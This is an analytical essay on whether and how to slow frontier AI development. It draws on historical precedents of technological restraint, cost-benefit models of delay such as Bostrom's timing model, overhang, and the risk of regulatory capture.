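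In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that an altered bacterium could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where AI researchers drew up their own principles in 2017. The 1975 participants replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and ruled out a few altogether.

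The pause lasted about seven months, and as far as anyone knows, scientists kept to it. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the rules into guidelines for the laboratories it funded. A few researchers broke them, but the agency soon began relaxing them because the experiments were proving safer than people had feared.

The biologists' slowdown is the closest precedent for pacing. They acted quickly, worked out precautions, and then carried on. But few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. An AI company that waits could lose a large part of its market, a much greater loss than the few months of research a biologist gave up.

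### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987, 13 years after the first warning, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs. They later strengthened it to phase out CFCs by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

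The Montreal Protocol has held better than any other agreement of its kind. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. Scientists detected one violation by sampling the air, without having to enter a factory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply.

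Companies such as DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, so they had less to lose from a ban. Members of the Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and rich countries paid some of poorer countries' costs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the protocol as an example of a ban on a dangerous technology, but finds no perfect analogy for halting AI. According to the paper, AI would probably need more monitoring, because data centres have many harmless uses and inspectors may struggle to tell these from dangerous ones.

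### Nuclear tests and nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a nuclear test ban in 1958. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that by early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The Americans wanted inspections because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty the three countries signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but did not ban underground tests.

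The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the open air after signing a treaty in 1963, but the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. A 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests has never come into force. Even so, North Korea was the only country to announce a test between 1999 and 2025.

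Daley points out that three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither number came from a technical expert. Every extra inspection would have given spies another opportunity. He thinks AI increases the risk of spying, because better analysis lets inspectors learn more secrets from the same records. He also warns that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to accept any monitoring.

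Limits on the weapons themselves took even longer. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority control of atomic energy. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, cites the lesson that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. China could raise the same objection to American chip controls. The review also finds that a new technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, even though most fail.

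America and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their nuclear forces until 1972. Later treaties and the end of the Cold War helped cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, New START, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this partly to the war in Ukraine and to American worries about China's growing arsenal. An agreement between two powers became harder to keep once a third began to catch up. Scher and colleagues foresee the same problem for an AI deal between America and China.

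### Editing genes that children inherit

Scientists can edit the genes of a human embryo so that the resulting person passes the changes on to later generations. In December 2015, scientists at an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy this way until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. The declaration was not binding, and three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. A third child with edited genes was born later. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

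No worldwide treaty covers the creation of gene-edited babies, but dozens of countries prohibit it, and by 2025 nobody besides He Jiankui had announced such a birth. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, finds it striking that countries barely pursue the genetic modification of people, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back.

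He Jiankui's experiment also shows the limits of a norm that relies on professional disapproval. It became public because he wanted credit, and a more secretive researcher might have gone unnoticed. His breach did the norm little harm because three gene-edited children can't transform a country's economy or army. If one AI developer broke an agreement by building a superintelligence, the others might have no chance to punish it.

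### A ban without inspections

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Less than three years later, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons. The convention was quick to negotiate partly because it included no system of inspections.

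The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) contrasts the convention with nuclear agreements that let inspectors into facilities, and concludes that the convention's lack of a formal verification system made the violations possible.

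Belfield (2022) adds in *Are you really in a race?* that Soviet officials assumed America would cheat too, although it had destroyed its weapons. Without inspections, the Soviet Union could cheat and could not see that its rival was honest. An AI agreement without inspections could fail for either reason.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who had to hold back | Value given up | Visibility of harm | Ease of checking | Substitutes |
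|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small number of laboratories | Months of research | Feared, never seen | Hard, but scientists knew each other's work | Less risky experiments |
| CFCs | Every country, but few large producers | Modest | High after 1985 | Easy, from air samples | Good ones within years |
| Nuclear tests and arms | Two main powers and a few others | Little in 1963, more later | High | Easy above ground, harder elsewhere | Underground tests, other weapons |
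| Heritable gene editing | Any well-equipped fertility clinic | Small so far | Low, and perhaps delayed for generations | Hard | Embryo screening for most inherited diseases |
| Biological weapons | Every country | Little for a nuclear power | Low, because programmes were secret | Hard, with no inspections | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
| Frontier AI | About ten companies, mostly in two countries | Possibly trillions of dollars and a military lead | Minor incidents so far | Fairly easy for chips, hard for algorithms | Existing models, which can do less |

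Restraint lasted best when those involved had to give up little. Governments accepted the 1963 nuclear test ban while they could still test underground, and chemical companies such as DuPont accepted the end of CFCs when they had substitutes to sell. Restraint may be easier with AI in one respect, because few developers can build the most advanced systems, but those developers would give up far more than DuPont did. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

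Five cases are too few to show which feature matters most. The Montreal Protocol addressed a visible harm, compliance was easy to check, and the chemicals it restricted had good substitutes, so nobody can tell how well it would have worked with only two of these advantages.

Timing may be a bigger problem than any feature in the table. The first limits on CFCs came 13 years after the warning, and the first test ban took nearly five years to negotiate. Amodei warned in September of what badly aligned agents could do within six to twelve months. Only the biologists' pause took effect that quickly, which was possible because they needed nobody's permission to stop their own work. The leading AI companies could also stop their work within weeks, if each believed the others would.

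### Races against rivals who were not racing

Belfield describes two occasions when talented and well-meaning Americans sped up a dangerous technology because of a mistake about a rival.

| | The German bomb | The missile gap |
|---|---|---|
| What Americans feared | Germany, where scientists had first split the atom, might get the bomb first | The Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by about 1960 |
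| What the rival believed | A bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war | Khrushchev knew he was bluffing about production |
| What was true | Germany decided against a full-scale project in June 1942 | The Soviet Union had four such missiles in 1961 |
| When Americans learned the truth | Between late 1944 and 1945 | 1961 |

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years. But in 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research, because they feared a German monopoly. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP. Belfield thinks the project may have brought the bomb forward by a decade, and that the Soviet Union could not have tested its own in 1949 without stealing American secrets. Nobody can check the estimate of a decade, since another country might have started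 a project after the war.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after hearing in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. According to Belfield, no other scientist resigned for that reason, and officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to keep him from explaining why he had left. His colleagues may have had less reason to be sure that there was no German bomb. *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies* argues that America could confidently rule one out only after it had reached German scientists. Work continued even after that, and America used the bomb against Japan three months after Germany surrendered.

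Belief in the missile gap also persisted partly because it was politically useful. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1958 and again when he ran for president, according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. American Heritage reports that President Eisenhower knew more about the true balance than the public did. Officials classified the 1961 estimate above top secret, but a senior defence official made the American lead public that October. The missile build-up continued even after the mistake had been corrected.

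Belfield also mentions an earlier "bomber gap". In the mid-1950s American intelligence predicted hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and America built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union made only 93 of the model that had caused the alarm, and design flaws kept the bomber from reaching the mainland United States.

Governments have also underestimated their rivals. Wohlstetter (1974) examined 51 official predictions about Soviet forces and found that after the missile gap, American officials underestimated how much the Soviet Union would build. Belfield acknowledges that American officials also expected the first Soviet atomic bomb to take much longer than it did. One reader objected that Belfield's essay relied on hindsight, since a German bomb was a reasonable fear in 1939. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to start, but thought they should have been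 quicker to reconsider.

Rendall and colleagues suspect that America is now making a similar mistake about China. Americans know more about Chinese AI than they knew about Soviet missiles, because anyone can download and test China's best public models. They know much less about what the Chinese government intends. Belfield suggests watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, where computing power is going and how much governments spend. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that countries can fake advances in AI fairly easily and so provoke others into chasing something that doesn't exist.

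### Whether a valuable technology can stay unbuilt

Grace argues that people slow down or abandon valuable technologies all the time, while opponents of a slowdown often say that someone will build any technology that is possible and profitable. Her examples include nuclear power, fracking, human cloning and geoengineering (the deliberate alteration of the climate). American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Development can also be slow when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think.

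In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas adds military examples. Governments gave up nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Countries also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. People at the time often thought such technologies were inevitable. Karpf, in *The Myth of Technological Inevitability*, recalls that between 1997 and 2002 WIRED regularly presented human cloning as the future and told readers to get used to it.

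Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, reply that these examples prove little. They work for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs. They argue that inventions arrive soon after they become possible, whoever makes them. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They also argue that countries can give up nuclear power because they have coal and gas, but that many countries built nuclear weapons because nothing can replace them. Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as an exception, but note that a country would wait decades for any advantage from it. They expect efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", as they think AI does.

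Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that nobody could prove this wrong, because its defenders can say of any unbuilt technology that its advantages weren't great enough. He also points out that substitutes don't have to exist already. Solar and wind power could not compete with coal until governments and investors paid to improve them, and he wants similar support for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Finally, he asks why a company that considers its product inevitable needs to recruit people to build it.

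The claim can be tested if someone judges a technology's advantages before knowing whether anyone will build it. Nuclear weapons count as important by that standard, and their history partly supports both sides. Only nine countries have them, although many more could have built them. Several that held back, such as Germany and Japan, relied on American protection as a kind of substitute. But nobody stopped the first few powers from building the bomb. With superintelligence, the first builder may matter most, so the success in limiting the later spread of nuclear weapons is only mildly reassuring.

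Barnett and colleagues accept that restrictions can cause delay, so their argument is much stronger against a halt lasting generations than against Amodei's extra year or two. Pacing requires only that people can delay a technology that is coming anyway.

Maas is also cautious about AI. He thinks restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, with an uncertain reward and no profitable products along the way; when one institution controlled it; or when the public disliked it. AI companies can sell each new model, and several of them compete. Of these conditions, only public dislike looks stronger now than when he wrote in 2022, since most Americans say AI is developing too quickly.

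### The problem of choosing cases

The choice of examples can make technological restraint look common or rare. Maas argues that people underestimate how common it is because cancelled weapons are much less well known than those that exist. But a list of cancelled projects can also exaggerate restraint, since some of them would never have worked. One of his examples is the early electric car, which he says declined because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine. The batteries of the time were also poor, and choosing a petrol car for its longer range isn't a form of restraint.

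AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition, counting a case only if someone gave up substantial value because of harms that would not directly affect them. The 1963 test ban is a doubtful example by that standard, because fallout landed on the testing countries' own citizens. The definition would exclude a company that stopped building superintelligence to save its own employees' lives. It is useful for asking whether ethics or concern for outsiders can overcome profit, but fear of a shared disaster is a different motive and might be stronger.

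Neither approach shows how often restraint succeeds. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases and says that many need much more study. The success rate also depends on how many comparable temptations people faced, which nobody has counted. If 80 of the cases are genuine, people resisted 80 percent of the temptations if there were 100, but only 4 percent if there were 2,000. Belfield's mistaken races have the same limitation, and he says he meant them as cautionary tales, not as evidence of what usually happens. A single genuine case refutes the claim that people can never hold back a valuable technology. But to estimate the chance that they will hold back AI, researchers would need to list technologies that looked both valuable and dangerous at the time, including the ones people went on to build.

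## Whether slowing down would do more harm than good

People who call rapid AI development a failure assume that slowing down would be better. Many people doubt this, including some who take the dangers seriously. A slowdown would delay any benefits of AI, and it might also make the technology more dangerous or put worse people in charge of it.

### Lives and wealth lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If very capable AI could prevent many of these deaths, people would die because it came late. A further year of delay is worthwhile when

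reduction in the chance of catastrophe × loss in a catastrophe > benefits lost in a year.

Suppose that safe superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths as soon as it arrived, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. A year's delay would then result in 31 million deaths that AI could have prevented. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 31 million / 8.2 billion, or 0.38 percentage points. Lost wealth raises this threshold a little. If AI would also add a tenth to world output, about $12 trillion a year, and we count $2 million as equal to one life, the lost output is equivalent to another 6 million deaths.

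| Assumptions | Lost in a year's delay | Lost in a catastrophe | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 31 million | 8.2 billion | 0.38 points |
| It would also add a tenth to world output | 37 million | 8.2 billion | 0.45 points |
| It would prevent all deaths | 62 million | 8.2 billion | 0.76 points |
| It would prevent half of all deaths, and 100 billion future people count | 31 million | 108 billion | 0.03 points |

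A one-year delay that lowered the risk from 10 percent to 9 would do more good than harm in every row of the table. A delay that lowered it by only a tenth of a percentage point would do so only in the last row, where the 100 billion people are roughly the number who will be born over the next 750 years at today's birth rate. Nobody has measured how much a year's delay would lower the risk, so the table can't settle whether to delay. It does show that someone who opposes any delay has to believe either that safety research is achieving very little or that the danger is already slight.

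The first three rows probably overstate the harm of delay, because they leave out the time cures would take to reach everyone and the chance that the AI goes wrong and saves nobody. Most proposals to slow down would also let people keep using existing models.

### Bostrom's case for moving fast

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book helped start the modern worry about superintelligence, surprised many readers with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He deliberately counts only the interests of people alive today.

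His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97 percent.

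Hardly anyone faces that choice, because a third option is to wait until the technology is safer. In Bostrom's timing model, p is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and safety research lowers it at a yearly rate r. People face a yearly risk of death of m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁.

The left side is the yearly reduction in the risk of catastrophe. The right side is the yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded, less the small risk that remains afterwards. If p is 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the left side is about 2.1 percentage points and the right side about 1.9, so it pays to wait, but only for eight months. The model recommends these delays:

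| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it barely improves, waiting achieves little.

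For an initial risk of 20 percent, the model's optimal delay is eight months, after which the risk is still about 18.6 percent. This result depends on an unrealistic death rate of 1 in 40 a year, or about 205 million deaths, which is more than three times the 62 million that Bostrom's own daily figure implies. He chose the rate to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most people alive today will die towards the end of that period, not evenly throughout it. With the actual death rate, the right side of the inequality starts at about half a percentage point instead of 1.9, and the optimal delay becomes several years.

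Bostrom adds that some delays get longer if people value distant years less, and shorter if they expect a much better life after the launch. He also argues that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so a policy that gives them priority would move faster.

Bostrom's most useful refinement is to consider when to pause. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system, and then to slow as they solve the easier problems. In one scenario, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first few months, 25 percent for the following year and 5 percent for some years after that. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and roughly halves it. He sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers build the capability quickly and then pause before deploying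 it widely. A pause that comes too early could also convince people that pausing is pointless. He stresses that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

Waiting for the best moment to pause is risky if models become dangerous before they are deployed, as the Hugging Face incident suggests they can. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this trade-off. What researchers learn in an early pause protects more of the later development, but it becomes less useful as models change. A later pause yields more relevant lessons but leaves the earlier stages unprotected, and the pause itself can be hazardous if the models are already too capable. In one scenario, a pause that begins when AI can take over programming lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15 percent, and no later start lowers it further. The size of that effect depends on the scenario's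 assumptions, but the result shows that "slow to berth" can come too late.

### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and Bostrom leaves this loss out. He notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be best if future people count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

Even then, waiting carries a risk, because nuclear war or a pandemic could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares this background danger with the danger of launching AI. If other threats carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and a successful launch would remove them, delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points a year. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, that means waiting 29 years,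 until the risk is below 1 percent. With the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, the best wait in Bostrom's model is eight months.

Binder was surprised by how easily humanity could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. The ethical assumption therefore matters more than most of the technical ones, and no experiment can settle it.

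Olle Häggström, a mathematician who admires Bostrom's earlier work, finds the new paper alarming. His *Full speed ahead!* objects that Bostrom cannot disown the conclusion by saying he explored only one ethical view, because Bostrom chose which view to explore first. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

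One could reply that nobody has asked dying patients to consent to a delay either. But people could correct a mistaken delay by ending it, whereas nobody could change course after an extinction. Ending the delay would still not help those who had died in the meantime.

### Whether progress would jump when a pause ended

A pause may only delay progress, which could then arrive suddenly. If companies stopped training new models while factories kept making chips and researchers kept improving algorithms, the first model trained after the pause could be far more capable than the last one before it. Researchers call the potential that builds up during a pause an *overhang*.

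A pause in AI training could end in a sudden jump if chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime. Suppose that each year the supply of chips doubles and better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given result by two-thirds. Effective computing power then grows sixfold a year, so after a two-year pause companies could train a model with 36 times as much, and society would have had no chance to learn from the models in between. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until someone can build superintelligence on ordinary consumer hardware, and nobody can control who builds it. Grace lists a related objection, that faster work now may make progress smoother, which may matter more for safety than the total time available.

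Without the pause, companies would have reached the same 36-fold increase by the same date, with less time for safety research on the way. But a pause would mean losing experience with the intermediate models. Companies could recover some of it by raising capabilities in steps once the pause ended, though they would be tempted to skip steps if they were racing again.

The size of the overhang depends on what the rule limits. If governments also restricted research, so that algorithms improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the increase built up over two years would be 9-fold instead of 36-fold. Pacing would create an even smaller overhang, because companies keep building models while it lasts. The objection is therefore strong against a short ban that covers only large training runs, but much weaker against a cap on research computing.

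Venkatesh Rao argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) that slowing down can speed up progress: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A careful pace could bring useful products sooner if haste leads to failures that force everyone to stop. In aviation, for example, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people, and American regulators grounded the model for 20 months.

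Over five years, a company that works at 80 percent of full speed makes 48 months' worth of progress, while one that works at full speed but has to stop for 20 months makes 40. The slower company makes more progress on average if going faster carries more than a 60 percent chance of such a stoppage. That is a high threshold for a single company. It may be lower for the whole industry, because one company's accident could bring restrictions on all of them.

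### Who would hold the power

Pacing AI requires someone to decide how fast it may develop, check that companies comply and punish those that don't. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports pacing, concedes on his blog thezvi that this gives some group of people a way to steer part of the world's future. He thinks this is a reason to design the mechanism well, since he expects AI to advance so much that someone will have to steer it anyway.

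The danger varies with the kind of pause. Bostrom compares three:

| Kind of pause | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company uses up its lead | It needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up | It may be too short to help |
| One government imposes a moratorium | It can last longer and bind every company in the country | Officials may exempt military projects or keep the ban too long |
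| Many governments agree on a ban | It can cover military projects too | It may become permanent, and enforcing it could lead to worldwide tyranny |

A pause that exempted the military could be worse than no pause. AI development would continue with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses, and whoever controlled the AI might use it to seize power in their own country.

Bostrom also explains how a temporary ban could last forever without anyone deciding that it should. He compares the officials in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but always prefers to wait another minute. Each time the agreed date for ending the ban arrives, the immediate danger looks larger than the distant benefit, so they postpone it again. A fixed expiry date would help, because officials would then need a new majority to extend the ban, rather than to end it.

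Enforcing a slowdown can give governments more power over ordinary people, but how much depends on the rules. Requiring about ten companies to log their computing jobs adds little. Tracking every group of more than 16 advanced chips, as the MIRI treaty draft proposes, adds much more, and the need for surveillance grows as algorithms improve. But unrestricted development can also concentrate power, since a company that automated its own research first might become stronger than any regulator. A powerful regulator is therefore better compared with a powerful company than with a world where nobody holds such power. Courts and elections can restrain the regulator, at least in a democracy, while a company that far ahead answers mainly to its owners.

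### When careful developers slow down first

A voluntary limit binds only the companies that accept it, and they are likely to be the most careful ones. Suppose a careful company has an 80 percent chance of building superintelligence first, and a careless rival has a 20 percent chance. The risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if the careful company is first and 20 percent if the rival is, so the total risk is 8 percent (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20). If the careful company slows down, the risk from its own superintelligence falls to 3 percent, but its rival's chance of being first rises to 40 percent. The total risk then rises to 9.8 percent (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 20). A law that cut the original risk from each company by two-fifths, without changing who was likely to be first, would lower the total from 8 percent to 4.8 percent.

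*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds a similar difference in a model where the second developer is six months behind. If both developers pause and keep to the agreement, the chance of a global catastrophe is 6.7 percent with a 24-month pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month pause. If the leader pauses alone and spends the time on safety, it can wait at most 12 months before its rival overtakes it, and the chance of catastrophe is 29 percent. In a version where AI would take twice as long to take off at full speed, the chances of catastrophe are 26, 10 and 49 percent, respectively. The shared pauses are longer, which accounts for some of their advantage, but a leader acting alone can't pause for longer without losing its lead.

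This objection applies more to one company slowing down by itself than to companies slowing down together. It does not rule out a short pause by a company with time to spare, and a national law removes the problem among companies in that country. But the law would not bind developers abroad, including those in China, and a strict one could drive some work underground or overseas. The example also assumes that the company that slows down is the safer one, which every company is inclined to believe about itself.

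### Whether the companies are serving themselves

When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development in September 2026, many observers asked what they stood to gain. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when rules end up protecting the companies they were meant to restrain.

EconoTimes, in an article first published in The Conversation, suggests several ways AI companies could gain from a slowdown. It could prevent stricter laws, such as Sanders's proposed ban. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. Companies that have spent enormous sums on their present models could recoup the money, and they would have a convenient excuse if their models stopped improving. They now seem unlikely to need that excuse, since the models they released in November improved faster than the earlier trend.

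The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, because he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. Karpf calls the September plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and expects the company to revise them whenever they get in its way. For example, requiring every company to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs would cost its rivals more than it would cost Anthropic.

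Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but banks admit supervisors only because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs.

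David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI "czar", attacked the proposal by asking why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). He said they were free to do so but should ask for nothing in return (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Instead of a system of official approval, he wanted to rely on product liability law, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. He also said of the fear about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) made the related charge that the companies want antitrust law suspended so that they can form a cartel.

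Sacks is right that any company can slow down alone, and Anthropic has since slowed down slightly. But a company acting alone may lose ground to its rivals, and companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law. They therefore need the government's help for a joint slowdown, which would do more good than one company slowing down alone.

Liability works well for ordinary accidents but poorly for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion, a hundredth of the harm.

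The companies would also lose from a slowdown, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next model and OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The fall in AI stocks after the September calls suggests that investors did not expect a slowdown to raise profits. The companies could still be acting out of self-interest, since a company might accept a small loss now to avoid a stricter law later.

Motives matter less if the rules are fair to newcomers. An audit that costs $50 million a year takes 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that brings in $100 million. Amodei's November principles cover only companies at or near the frontier, which spares most small ones but could still burden a challenger just as it began to threaten the leaders. By contrast, a speed limit that depends on capability restrains the leaders most and gives others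 time to catch up, so a company that wanted only to protect its lead would have little reason to favor one.

Amodei's later proposal to make evaluators compulsory also answers part of Karpf's criticism, though it leaves open who would pay them and how much. Samrat X and Sharma's *The men building AI want us to fear it* (2026) points out that the heads of AI companies may be trying to fool the public and AI may still threaten everyone's life. If so, legislators can take the warning seriously and still refuse to let the companies write the rules. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested that the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. It would be hard to accuse a company of capture if it supported enforcement that it had not designed and that cost it more than it cost its competitors.
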